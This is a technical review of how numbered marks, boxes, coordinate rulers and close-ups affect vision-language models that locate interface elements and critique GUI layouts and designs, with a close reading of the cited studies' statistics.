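*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced numbered labels, mostly for photographs, to help GPT-4V locate objects. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, could describe a picture but struggled to give accurate coordinates for anything in it, even a dog.

Photographs have no DOM, so the researchers used segmentation models, which divide an image into regions that follow the outlines of objects. They put a number on each region and let GPT-4V answer with the number. A program then looked up the region's outline.

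A number placed in the middle of each region can land on the wrong object. If a cup stands in the middle of a table, both numbers end up on the cup. Yang and colleagues therefore start with the smallest region and work upwards. They subtract the smaller regions from each larger one, then place its number at the point farthest from any remaining edge. The table's number moves to the widest free part of the table's surface. If a region is so small that its number would cover it, they put the number just beside it.

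RefCOCOg tests whether a model can find the object that a phrase describes, such as one of several laptops on a table. The researchers used 177 phrases and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. GPT-4V got 25.7% right when it had to write coordinates and 86.4% when it could answer with the number of a label.

The numbers let the model choose among ready-made regions instead of answering an open question. MaskDINO, a specialised segmentation model, had drawn the regions, and the result depended heavily on their quality. In a stricter version of the test that scores the exact outline, the average IoU rose from 0.76 to 0.90 when the researchers replaced MaskDINO's regions with hand-made ones. Every phrase also referred to something in the picture, so the test measured how well the model could locate an object. The model never had to search for a fault that might not exist.

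LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, two open models of the time, could hardly interpret the numbers. Even GPT-4V made mistakes when a number fell on a neighbouring object, for example when a lawn's label landed on a person. On screens of text and figures, a drawn "7" may also look like part of the page.

Newer models need less help with coordinates. In *MUIAnno*, Parvez, Mufti and colleagues (2026) asked general VLMs to list every element on 1,000 iPhone screens with its type and box. GPT-5.4 found 75% of the elements, with the correct type and an IoU of at least 0.5, and 65% of the elements it reported were correct. Its F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task is too different from RefCOCOg for a direct comparison, but a model that can box most elements unaided has less to gain from numbered labels than GPT-4V had. The remaining gain is probably in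 icons, status dots and crowded areas, where these models most often missed elements or misplaced their boxes.

### Numbering elements instead of regions

Developers of AI agents soon applied the idea to screens, which often come with an exact list of elements. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark for agents on websites, a script draws a numbered box around every element a user can interact with, and the model also receives the elements as text. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer, takes the boxes of clickable buttons from the accessibility tree, a description of the screen that software provides for screen readers.

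A segmentation model outlines what is visible. Depending on its settings, it may treat a card with a heading and a button as one region or as several, and it may outline two overlapping labels as one shape. The DOM lists those labels separately, with their text and type, so it is better suited to finding overlaps. But it also lists a button hidden behind a pop-up, and that button's number would appear on the pop-up. The DOM has no entries for the objects inside a photograph or a chart stored as a single image.

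Accessibility trees vary in quality too. In *OSWorld*, some programs supported them so poorly that the overlay contained misleading boxes. The paper suggests this as one possible reason agents did badly with numbered screenshots.

A judge needs numbers on anything that could be faulty, not just on the clickable elements an agent needs numbered. Under *VisualWebArena*'s rule, the clipped label on the pricing page would get no number because it is plain text, and the Basic card would get none because it is a background.

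Numbering every element crowds the image. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a system that rates an agent's possible next actions, avoids this by making a separate copy of the screenshot for each possible click and drawing a single red circle on the target, with a radius of 25 pixels. A judge could use this method to recheck one suspected fault, but a full check of a page with 27 elements would require 27 images.

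### A fault-finder for split screens

*Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses numbered elements to find faults in the graphical user interfaces (GUIs) of Android apps. It covers apps in split-screen mode and on foldable phones, where a sudden loss of space can cut off text or make buttons overlap.

Their system has four stages. First, a testing tool explores each app, splits and folds the screen, and drags the window's edge up and down. It saves the screenshot, the element tree and details such as the window mode for each stable state.

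In the second stage, the system cleans the tree by dropping backgrounds, dividers, shadows, elements less than 5 pixels wide or high, and containers that have no text and don't respond to taps. It links nearby elements and follows the links from the top left, so that the list roughly matches the order in which a person would read the screen.

In the third stage, the system draws each remaining element's box and number on the screenshot. It also lists each numbered element's type, text and coordinates, and whether the element is clickable. The VLM receives the marked screenshot, the list and the window mode.

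In the fourth stage, the prompt takes the VLM through three steps. The model first surveys the screen for risky regions. It then checks these for specific faults, such as cut-off text or a covered button, using both the image and the coordinates. Finally, it writes a report with the type of fault, the numbers of the elements involved, the evidence and a short explanation.

Suppose a shopping app running in half a screen shows a price, marked 4, from (40, 300) to (320, 340), and a "Buy" button, marked 7, from (200, 320) to (340, 368). In the first step, the model might flag that the button seems to cover the price. In the second step, the coordinates confirm an overlap of 120 × 20 pixels. The report would list an occlusion fault at elements 4 and 7, and a developer could find both in the code without measuring anything.

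The VLM is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which the researchers fine-tuned on 164 examples, 30 of which had no faults. They tested the system on 50 apps with about 1,800 screenshots each. Split and folded windows exposed far more layout faults than full-screen mode. Cases of cut-off text rose from 1,242 to 3,528, and cases of covered elements from 414 to 1,224.

The researchers compared their system with YOLO, a general object detector, and with the image classifier from OwlEye, the project behind the Android screenshots in *ScreenProof*. The table shows each method's F1 score in split and folded windows.

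| Fault | Zhang and colleagues | YOLO | OwlEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered element | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Overlapping text | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Cut-off text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Missing image | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Empty display | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The system's F1 values for layout faults are probably too high, because the recall figures mix two settings. For covered elements, the reported recall of 86.8% is 1,063 detections divided by 1,224 true faults. The detections come from both full-screen and split or folded windows, but the faults come only from split or folded windows. Counting only the 765 detections from those windows gives a recall of 62.5%. The same correction lowers recall from 80.5% to 56% for overlapping text and from 72% to 51% for cut-off text. Recall for the two competing systems uses the same formula, so the ranking may still be right.

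The results for whole apps are also hard to interpret. In split and folded windows, the system flagged 40 of the 50 apps as faulty, with a reported false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 11.1%. No division of the 50 apps into faulty and sound ones can produce both rates. The 10% would match 4 false alarms among the 40 flagged apps, but then at most 14 apps were sound, and the system flagged more than a quarter of them.

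The lead over YOLO is largest for covered elements and disappears for cut-off text. The numbers and coordinates could explain this pattern, since a covered element involves two boxes and cut-off text only one. But a large VLM may also be better at telling a real occlusion from a harmless badge or floating button. Zhang and colleagues didn't run their system without the marks, and neither rival contains a language model, so the gains could come from the numbers, the list of coordinates, the three-step prompt, the extra training or the VLM itself.

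No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored the same interface judge on the same screens with and without boxes or numbers. Sun and colleagues' red-box test can't substitute for such a study, because its boxes surrounded only real defects. The best evidence for numbered labels is still the 2023 result on pointing at objects in photographs. It gives some reason to expect that labels will help a judge refer more clearly to the right element, but hardly any to expect that they will help it notice more faults.

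### Boxes without a DOM

Sometimes there is no element list to read, such as when a developer has only an image of a design or when a program draws its own interface, so a model has to detect the elements from pixels. Gurbuz and colleagues built ScreenParse to train such models, so they needed correct boxes on hundreds of thousands of pages.

The researchers used a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check the boxes. A program drew all of a page's boxes on its screenshot, and the model scored the result from 0 to 100. The researchers prompted it to look for missing elements, boxes over empty space and duplicates, to pay little attention to the names of the element types, and not to count a button inside a navigation bar as a duplicate. They discarded pages that scored below 70, a threshold they set with the help of human checks. The VLM judged marked screenshots, but its task was to find faults in the overlay,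 not in the page.

Even so, some errors remain in the dataset, often because of adverts, pop-ups or faulty rendering. Hand-drawn boxes have errors too. In *MUIAnno*, where people with interface design experience drew the boxes, reviewers corrected about 14% of the annotations.

The main measure in ScreenParse is PageIoU, the IoU between the total area covered by the predicted boxes and the total area covered by the true boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.29 without special training. ScreenVLM, a model with only 316 million parameters trained on the dataset, scored 0.61, and RT-DETRv2, an object detector trained on the same data, scored 0.60.

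A high PageIoU doesn't guarantee that each element has its own box to number. One large box over a row of five buttons covers the right pixels but can't show which button is at fault. On phone screens, which were not in the training data, ScreenVLM's boxes covered 85% of the target pixels, but it drew a separate box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for only 7% of the target elements. RT-DETRv2 did so for 58% on phone screens and 77% on web pages.

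ScreenVLM also writes its coordinates on a grid from 0 to 500. In a 1440 × 900 pixel window, one grid step is 2.9 pixels across and 1.8 pixels down, so rounding can hide a one-pixel misalignment. Detected boxes are therefore less reliable for calculations than boxes from the DOM.

Missing boxes are the bigger problem for an overlay. If a detector boxes 58% of the elements on a phone screen, a judge that may answer only with label numbers cannot report faults in many of the others. The prompt should therefore let the judge describe an unmarked element or give its coordinates.

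## How drawn marks can distort a verdict

Boxes and labels change the image that the judge has to assess. An agent that only has to click can usually cope with this, because it needs to identify the right element, not assess its design. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under time pressure, shrinks a 1920 × 1080 desktop to 768 × 432 pixels and adds numbered marks for the targets. At that size, a button that was 8 pixels too low is only about 3 pixels too low. An agent can still click it, but a judge would have little chance of noticing the misalignment.

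An agent can also work from part of the screen. In *Less is More* (2025), a study of phone agents, accuracy in choosing the next action was 68.8% with only the half of the screenshot that contained the target and 66.0% with the whole screenshot. A judge needs the whole screenshot because the other half may contain the fault, or the sibling elements that reveal it.

### What a box hides or alters

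Suppose a program draws a box 2 pixels thick just inside the edges of each pricing card. The Basic card's wrong radius changes about 50 pixels at each corner, and the box covers about 35 of them, or about 45 if its line is 3 pixels thick. The boxes also add right angles at the corners of every card, so the two correct cards look more like the faulty one.

Drawing a box just outside a card's edge leaves the card's corners visible but covers some of the space around it. If two elements are 8 pixels apart and each gets a box with a 2-pixel outline, only 4 pixels of background remain between them, and a judge may rate the layout as cramped.

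A mark can distort how a judge perceives colour even where it covers nothing. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), VLMs tend to infer an object's colour from its surroundings. *RESAnything* (2025), which presents a system that finds objects in photographs from a description, reports that the colours of boxes and outlines affected how the model described an object, even when the prompt told it which mark to focus on.

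A translucent highlight can still distort a verdict because it changes the colours beneath it. A 30% red tint turns a white card pink, which matters if the judge is supposed to check the card's colour. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), a study of robots, reports stable performance when the highlight's opacity was between 30% and 70%, and a drop only when it was solid. That result doesn't show that tints are safe for checking colour, because a robot can recognise a cup through a tint.

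### How much the style of a mark matters

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's answers depend on the look of the marks, using two tasks with photographs. In relative depth, the model says which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In semantic correspondence, it sees a marked point in one photograph and picks the point in a second photograph that is on the same part of an object.

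Both tasks come from BLINK, a benchmark of questions that people can answer at a glance. BLINK has only about 100 questions per task, so the researchers built VPBench, a larger version with 35,088 annotated images. The default mark was a small red circle with its label above. They compared it with 16 variants that differed in colour, shape, size, label position, text size or label type, using the same photographs and questions.

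The paper's opening figure shows accuracy swings of up to 13% for one model, and its introduction reports a largest swing of 21%. The table shows the percentage-point changes in accuracy that three of the variants caused for all nine models on semantic correspondence.

| Model | Default accuracy | Blue mark | Smaller label text | Label on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | −2.1 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
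| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | −4.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | +0.1 | −17.1 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | −0.1 | −6.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8% | −0.9 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | −2.1 | −2.6 | −5.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.9% | −2.6 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.3% | −1.1 | −7.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 30.7% | −1.5 | −1.2 | −3.1 |

The smaller text moved Llama 4 Scout from third place to sixth. On the depth task, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red marks and lost to it with blue ones, though only the colour had changed. No style was best or worst for every model. To rule out chance, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the questions and compared two styles on each sample. For every model, at least one style had a statistically significant effect.

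Some of the changes in rank are smaller than they sound. On BLINK's depth task, square marks dropped InternVL3-8B from fourth place to eighth, while larger label text lifted it to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published scores are consistent with a sample of 85 questions, in which case the fall reflects 11 fewer correct answers, but the rise reflects only one more for InternVL3-8B and one fewer for Gemini. Feng and colleagues also chose the sample and the marking style together, to show how someone could manipulate a leaderboard.

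Even JPEG compression too mild for people to notice changed the ranking of models on BLINK's depth task, while rankings on a benchmark without marks barely changed. In a blog post, *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, the researchers add that these ranking changes are much smaller with a larger test set.

None of these results come from interface judging. The questions also depend on the marks, so the researchers couldn't test unmarked images. Their results show that the style of a mark matters, but not that a marked image is worse than a clean one. Llama 4 Scout may have lost 17 points simply because it couldn't read the tiny labels. That would still be a problem for a judge, which might see the fault correctly but report the wrong label number.

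The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer work suggests the sensitivity persists. In *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026), models had to decide whether a rectangle drawn on a photograph hid a particular object. Changing only the rectangle's colour altered the rates of both misses and false alarms, and the trend differed between models.

*VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tested 28 models on 355 combinations of mark shape, colour, thickness and other features. On average, models answered 87% of the questions about boxes correctly, but only 67% of those about points. Thin to medium lines in a colour that contrasts with the background tended to work best.

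One of their tasks does use interfaces: the model sees a mark on a screen and chooses the name of the marked element from up to four options. Average accuracy was 93%, so most models can tell which element a mark refers to, though not necessarily what is wrong with it. The best mark style also varied with the task. DeepSeek-VL2 scored 19 points lower on this task with the style it had recognised best in photographs than with one picked at random from the styles that worked best across all models.

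### Red boxes on real web pages

In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) drew boxes on the kind of page a judge would see. They studied SeeAct, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, such as renting the cheapest SUV. For each step, a ranking model selects the 50 most relevant page elements, and the system splits the page into four sections. A VLM looks at each section and proposes an action or none. A second step matches each proposal to an element in the HTML, and a language model then chooses one of the proposals.

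In the "visual clues" condition, the screenshot had red boxes around the selected elements, drawn using coordinates from the Mind2Web dataset. The default condition had no boxes. The table compares the two on 490 actions. "Planning" is the share of cases where the VLM described the right element, and "final choice" is the share where the agent chose the right action.

| Model | Planning, no boxes | Planning, boxes | Final choice, no boxes | Final choice, boxes |
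|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.6% | 56.6% | 37.8% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.2% | 57.8% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6% | 58.6% | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 54.2% | 55.4% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 75.0% | 54.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 60.6% | 33.9% | 31.8% |

With boxes, planning improved for five of the six models, but the final choice got worse for four, with losses ranging from 5 actions for GPT-4o to 37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning gains are uncertain because the classifier that matched the VLM's descriptions to page elements was right only 86% of the time.

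Part of the loss probably comes from boxes prompting extra proposals rather than from hidden pixels. With boxes, the VLM proposed an action in 2.9 of the four sections on average, compared with 2.5 without them. The accuracy of the final choice fell from 73% with two proposals to 56% with four. A judge might similarly find something to criticise in each box.

Röder and colleagues also report that the boxes cluttered the page. The ranking model often selected several nested elements, such as a menu, an item in it and the link inside that item. Their boxes lay close together and covered parts of neighbouring elements. A parent container's box could also cut across surrounding elements. Other boxes surrounded nothing visible, because they belonged to elements without text or to the items of a closed dropdown menu. Removing near-duplicate and hidden elements before drawing would prevent some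 of this clutter.

An agent may get past such clutter if it can still read the right link, but a judge could mistake two crossing boxes for overlapping elements, or an empty box for a missing image. It is unclear how often this would happen. Röder and colleagues didn't count the hidden elements or test whether they caused the wrong choices, and they chose the settings for their example image to exaggerate the problem. All six models date from 2024, and current ones may handle the clutter better.

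### Remedies

A common suggestion is to give the judge a clean copy of the screenshot beside the marked one. The closest test is in *RESAnything*, where a VLM describes candidate regions of a photograph so that the system can pick the one that fits a phrase. The researchers varied the views the VLM received and measured the average IoU between the chosen region and the true one.

Pairing a clean copy of the whole photograph with a copy that had the region outlined scored only 0.48, while pairing a clean cut-out of the region with a boxed copy of the whole photograph scored 0.72. The developers explain that the cut-out shows the object's true colours and the box shows where it is. They didn't test the outlined photograph alone, so the clean copy may still have helped a little. The result favours giving a judge a marked overview and unmarked crops, which keep the original pixels, rather than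 two full screenshots. But nobody seems to have tried this with interface faults, and a fault that depends on distant sibling elements may not fit into a crop.

The prompt can also list the boxes as coordinates, leaving the image unmarked. In *How Can Objects Help Video-Language Understanding?* (2025), boxes drawn on video frames worked less well than the same boxes given as text.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) that highlighting can raise a judge's score without any gain in quality. When a judge compares two pages, using the same kind of marks on both is therefore a reasonable precaution, but no study here tested whether it makes the comparison fair. It may not, because the same marking rule affects different pages differently. A page with 60 elements gets more than twice as many boxes as one with 27, which makes it look more crowded. Boxes could also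 hide a real difference. If two versions of the pricing page differ only in the Basic card's corners, boxes on both could cover most of that difference and produce a tie.

Marking only the elements in question reduces clutter. Röder and colleagues report preliminary signs that merging neighbouring boxes could help, but they didn't compare a few boxes with many. However, a single box around a suspected fault draws the judge's attention to that spot and suggests that something is wrong there. A sensible but untested remedy is to let the judge inspect the unmarked page first, then mark the suspected element together with a few sound ones.

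Experimental evidence supports describing the marks in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues added a short description, the average accuracy of InternVL3-78B rose from 81% to 88%. Most of the gain came from filled masks and points, while accuracy on boxes barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.3%.

Feng and colleagues recommend averaging results over several marker styles. They didn't test whether this makes verdicts more accurate, but their figures show how it reduces the effect of one bad style. Averaged over all 16 variants, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on semantic correspondence is 1.9 points below its default, compared with 17.1 points below for the smaller text alone. Averaging requires running the judge once for each style.

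Another option is to choose a style for each image. In *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), this worked better than a random style or the best single style at keeping models from reporting objects that weren't there, but it fell far short of always picking the ideal style. Neither averaging nor choosing can recover details that every style covers, such as parts of a card's corners when all the boxes run along its inside edge.

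## Coordinate rulers and close-up patches in design critique

Rulers along the edges of a screenshot cover almost none of the page, so they avoid most of the distortions that boxes and labels cause. A team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind tested rulers, later adding close-ups, and asked design experts to rate the resulting critiques.

The tests use *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 3,059 critiques of 983 Android screens by seven human designers. Each critique names the expected standard, explains how the design falls short and proposes a fix, with a box around the relevant area of the screen. The designers also rated each screen's aesthetics, usability and overall quality out of 10.

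The critiques are an imperfect standard. Six of the seven designers had at most two years of professional experience, and only one designer reviewed each screen. The designers also read 5,927 comments that Gemini Pro Vision, a Google model from 2023, had written in advance. They accepted 776 (13%), and about a third of the accepted comments appear only because the model raised them. The download page, *UICrit Dataset*, offers a larger version with 11,344 critiques of 1,000 screens, each reviewed by three people.

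### The first test of rulers

Duan and colleagues first asked Gemini to write comments and draw a box for each in a single answer, but this made the comments worse. So they split the task into two prompts, one for the comments and one for the boxes. For the second prompt, they compared four versions of the screenshot.

| Version of the screenshot | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.004 |
| Grid lines over the whole screen | 0.00001 |
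| Numbered patches over the whole screen | 0.222 |
| Coordinates along the edges | 0.186 |

With patches, the model only had to list the numbers of the squares that covered the problem. The researchers still chose the rulers, because the patches sometimes formed irregular shapes and gave less precise boxes.

The test covered only 14 comments on six screens. The IoU of 0.004 for the unmarked screenshot is also suspiciously low. Two boxes half as wide as the screen and a fifth as high, placed at random, have an average IoU of about 0.1. The model was probably writing its coordinates on a different scale, or in a different order, from what the program expected. If so, the rulers may have helped mainly by showing the model which units to use, and less by helping it see where things were.

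### What the 55% gain refers to

*UICrit* is best known for a reported 55% improvement in AI feedback, based on six design experts' ratings of comments on six screens. A valid comment earned 1 point, a partly valid one 0.5 and an invalid one 0, and a wrong box lowered the score. Gemini averaged 0.31 without aids and 0.48 with them, a gain of 0.17 points, or 55%. The human designers' comments averaged 0.75.

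The aided version had both rulers and eight worked examples, which were screens of similar appearance and purpose with their critiques, so their effects can't be separated. A smaller test suggests that much of the improvement came from the examples. When Gemini commented on one marked region of a screen, without rulers, eight examples raised its score from 0.24 to 0.44.

With the aids, the model also wrote fewer comments, 14 instead of 29. Multiplying the number of comments by their average score gives a total of about 9 without the aids and 6.7 with them, so the higher average came from leaving out bad comments rather than finding more problems. The experts preferred the shorter set 67% of the time.

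### From a comment to a checked box

Much the same team then built a longer process, described by Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation*. (They revised the paper in May 2025.) It sends a model six kinds of prompt, each with its own instructions and worked examples:

1. The model reads the screenshot and three sets of design guidelines, and writes a list of comments.
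2. It rereads the list beside the screenshot and removes comments that seem wrong.
3. It takes one comment at a time and draws a box for it. Rulers along the edges of the screenshot run from 0 to 9 across and from 0 to 16 down.
4. It checks the box against a close-up of that region, which includes a margin around the box, the box's outline in blue and rulers along the edges. It also sees the whole screenshot and its earlier corrections. It either accepts the box or writes new coordinates, and the check repeats until it accepts one or reaches a limit.
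5. It validates the comment and box together. If both are right, the program keeps them, and if both are wrong, it discards them. If only one is wrong, the program sends that one back for correction.
6. It rewrites a wrong comment whose box does contain a design problem, using the same close-up, and returns the pair to step 5.

Suppose a login screen has a "Forgot password?" link in pale grey that is hard to read. On the rulers, the link extends from (5.5, 10.2) to (8.5, 10.8). In step 3, the model might read off whole numbers and draw a box from (5, 10) to (9, 11). That box contains the link but is more than twice its size, so the IoU is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. In the close-up, the empty space around the text is obvious. The model might shrink the box so that it extends from (5.4, 10.1) to (8.6, 10.9), which raises the IoU to 0.70.

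Duan and colleagues used separate prompts for drawing boxes and checking them because models tend to favour their own earlier answers. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected a box 1.25 times and GPT-4o 0.88 times. A complete run took about seven model calls.

The checking step needs examples of boxes being corrected, but UICrit contains only finished boxes, so the researchers used a program to create the examples by distorting designers' boxes. For each box, the program picks a random number of distortions, up to a set maximum. If the maximum is four and it picks three, it first shifts and resizes the box at three quarters of full strength, then at half, then at a quarter, and ends with the designer's original. At full strength, a shift can push the box to the edge of the screen. If the program picks zero, the example contains only the correct box, which shows the model when to stop.

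A more elaborate method worked less well. It started each example at a region that looked like the one the model had just boxed, then moved step by step to the correct place. Gemini's average IoU was 0.333 with these examples and 0.357 with random distortions.

### How much each aid improved the boxes

To measure the box steps alone, the researchers gave each model a comment from UICrit and compared the model's box with the designer's. They added one aid at a time.

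| Aids | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.233 |
| Rulers | 0.180 | 0.249 |
| Rulers and examples of finished boxes | 0.267 | 0.319 |
| The same, plus close-up checks without examples | 0.279 | 0.319 |
| The same, plus close-up checks with examples | 0.357 | 0.345 |

Rulers alone added 0.060 for Gemini and 0.016 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o already placed boxes about twice as well as Gemini without any aids, so it may have needed the rulers less.

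Examples of finished boxes added more, 0.087 for Gemini and 0.070 for GPT-4o. The program picked examples whose comments resembled the current one, so a model that had to box pale text was shown how designers had boxed other pale text. The examples may have taught the model the designers' habits as well as where to look. For example, when text in a list is too small, a designer could reasonably box one line or the whole list. According to *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (2026), which used UICrit to test image editing, most of the dataset's boxes cover less than 20% of the screen. A model that learned to draw smaller boxes would probably score higher even if it understood the comments no better.

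Without examples, the close-up checks added only 0.012 for Gemini, and GPT-4o accepted every box unchanged. With examples, the checks added 0.090 for Gemini and 0.026 for GPT-4o over the version without checks. Besides an enlarged view, a model therefore needed to learn that the box might be wrong and how to correct it.

Even the 0.090 can't be credited to enlargement alone, because the checking step also gives the model a second attempt, an outline of its box and a record of its corrections, and the researchers didn't test those without the close-up. They also measured the effect of rulers only before adding examples, so it is unclear how much rulers would help a model that already had examples.

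The method also helped models find objects in photographs. The test used mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds objects and draws boxes around them. The box checks raised Gemini's score from 13.1 to 15.8 and GPT-4o's from 15.8 to 17.8. A model trained for the task scored 39.3.

When an app's layout data is available, a simpler way to adjust a box is to replace it with the best-matching element's box from that data. Duan and colleagues did this for some of their final boxes and show clear improvements on several screens, but they give no average. This method can't correct a box that is closest to the wrong element. It also fails when a comment is about a missing button, since there is no element to match.

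### Why the experts saw less improvement

In a separate study, 18 design experts rated comments on 33 screens, with three experts per screen. The comments came from Gemini using the full process, from the earlier *UICrit* method as a baseline, and from human designers. The experts scored each comment from 0 to 1, as before, and ranked the three sets from 1 (best) to 3.

| Measure | Baseline | Full process | Human designers |
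|---|---|---|---|
| Comment quality | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Average rank of the set | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| IoU for comments rated at least partly valid | 0.423 | 0.451 | not measured |

Comment quality rose by only 0.02, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the human designers. The improvement in average rank closed half of the gap, which is the 50% figure in the paper's abstract. Experts preferred the full process's set to the baseline's 58% of the time, and to the human set 38% of the time.

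The gain in quality was small mainly because the experts never saw the model's boxes. The researchers agreed on a correct box for each AI comment and showed that one instead, so that the experts would judge only the text. A better box from the model could therefore raise the score only indirectly, by giving the validation and rewriting steps a better view of the problem.

Most of the improvement in the comments' text seems to have come from a step that uses no grounding aid. The researchers measured how closely each comment's meaning matched the most similar human comment on the same screen. Gemini's average rose from 0.651 to 0.694 when the model filtered its list of comments while viewing the unmarked screenshot, and all the later steps raised it only to 0.702. For GPT-4o, filtering contributed 0.012 of the total gain of 0.021. However, this measure is crude. A version of Meta's Llama 3.2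 that the researchers trained on UICrit scored 0.842, even though it mostly repeated a few stock criticisms.

Filtering removed many generic comments, such as advice to test the design with users, but it sometimes removed valid ones too, a loss the average quality score doesn't capture. On one screen, the process deleted the only correct comment and kept a wrong one, then considerably improved the wrong comment's box.

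The experts also disagreed about what counts as a valid comment. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.22 for comment quality and 0.29 for the rankings. Even the human designers' comments averaged 0.56, so there was little room to improve on the baseline. With so much disagreement and only 33 screens, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

Box placement also improved much less in the full process than in the isolated test. Gemini's IoU nearly doubled in the isolated test, from the 0.180 it scored with the baseline's method. In the full process, its IoU for comments that the experts accepted rose only from 0.423 to 0.451. These two scores are higher than those in the isolated test because the comments were different and the researchers, rather than the UICrit designers, set the correct boxes.

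A third comparison used each model's own comments and treated the box of the most similar human comment as correct. Gemini's IoU rose from 0.176 with the baseline to 0.199 with the full process, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.257 to 0.275. These gains appeared only after validation, a step that also discards bad pairs. Before it, the scores were 0.173 and 0.259, about the same as the baseline's.

Duan and colleagues suspect that the baseline's score is inflated because its boxes often covered most of the screen. If the true area covers 12% of a screen, a box that contains it and covers 60% scores an IoU of 0.2. A tighter box scores higher when it is in the right place but 0 when it misses the area entirely. The baseline's boxes could therefore be less useful to a designer than its IoU suggests.

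The comparison with the baseline can't show whether rulers improve a critique, since both versions had them. It also can't isolate the effect of the close-ups, because the full process added filtering, examples of finished boxes, validation and rewriting, and the experts rated only the final result. A fairer test would keep the comments fixed, change only the aid used to place the boxes, and show the experts the model's own boxes.

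### Evidence from newer models

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the box test with models from 2025 or 2026. A few studies have reused parts of the method or the dataset.

In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) scored newer models' critiques of UICrit screens. Without examples or rulers, GPT-5 averaged 0.37 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.35. Both scored below the 0.48 that the much older Gemini had reached with aids, but the comparison is weak because different people may have rated the newer models. The scores and comment counts for Gemini and the human designers match those published in 2024, so Bougie and colleagues probably copied them.

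Their own system, a smaller model trained to predict and explain people's answers about interfaces, reached 0.54. It also placed boxes better than the 2024 ruler method but slightly worse than the numbered patches. Its training improved the comments more clearly than the boxes, while the close-up checks improved the boxes more clearly.

Worked examples are less useful when they come from a different kind of design. In *SlideAudit*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used critiques of phone screens from UICrit as examples when asking GPT-4o to find faults in presentation slides. It scored an F1 of 0.477, compared with 0.476 for a plain prompt. A list of 19 slide faults with definitions raised the score to 0.655. They didn't test boxes with the UICrit examples. In a separate test, GPT-4o received that list and the coordinates of every object on the slide, but its boxes for correctly identified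 faults had an average IoU of only 0.248.

An, Sun and colleagues (2026) found another gap between locating flaws and judging whether they exist in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, a study of posters and similar designs. They trained a model on explanations that linked each design principle to boxes on the image. The model improved by about 17% at drawing a box around a flaw, but by only 6% at deciding whether there was one.

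*AUV-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on 1,395 web interfaces. The models' overall scores agreed moderately with those of professional designers, but the best model got the whole chain of diagnosis exactly right in only 24.7% of cases.

Better box placement would probably help current judges less than it would have helped the 2024 models. When Sun and colleagues relaxed the IoU threshold, gpt-6.1-sol's F1 rose only from 0.30 to 0.36, about as small a gain as Gemini 4 Argon's.

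## What enlarging part of a screenshot adds

Duan and colleagues' close-up checks changed too many things at once to show what enlargement alone contributes. That contribution depends partly on how much of the screenshot already reaches the model.

### Pixel budgets

A model's pixel budget is the most pixels an image can have before the provider's software shrinks it. A screenshot of a full web page, 1280 pixels wide and 8000 high, has 10.24 megapixels. If a model's budget is 0.65 megapixels, the software shrinks the page about fourfold per side, to roughly 322 × 2016 pixels. Text that was 14 pixels high is then about 3.5 pixels high, too small for most letters to keep their shape. An 8-pixel misalignment shrinks to 2 pixels.

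Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, list the visual token limits of the models they tested. To find a limit, they sent square test images of increasing size until the number of visual tokens stopped growing. The table applies some of their figures, and Anthropic's published limits for Claude, to the example page.

| Model | Limit | Height of 14-pixel text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.65 megapixels | 3.5 pixels |
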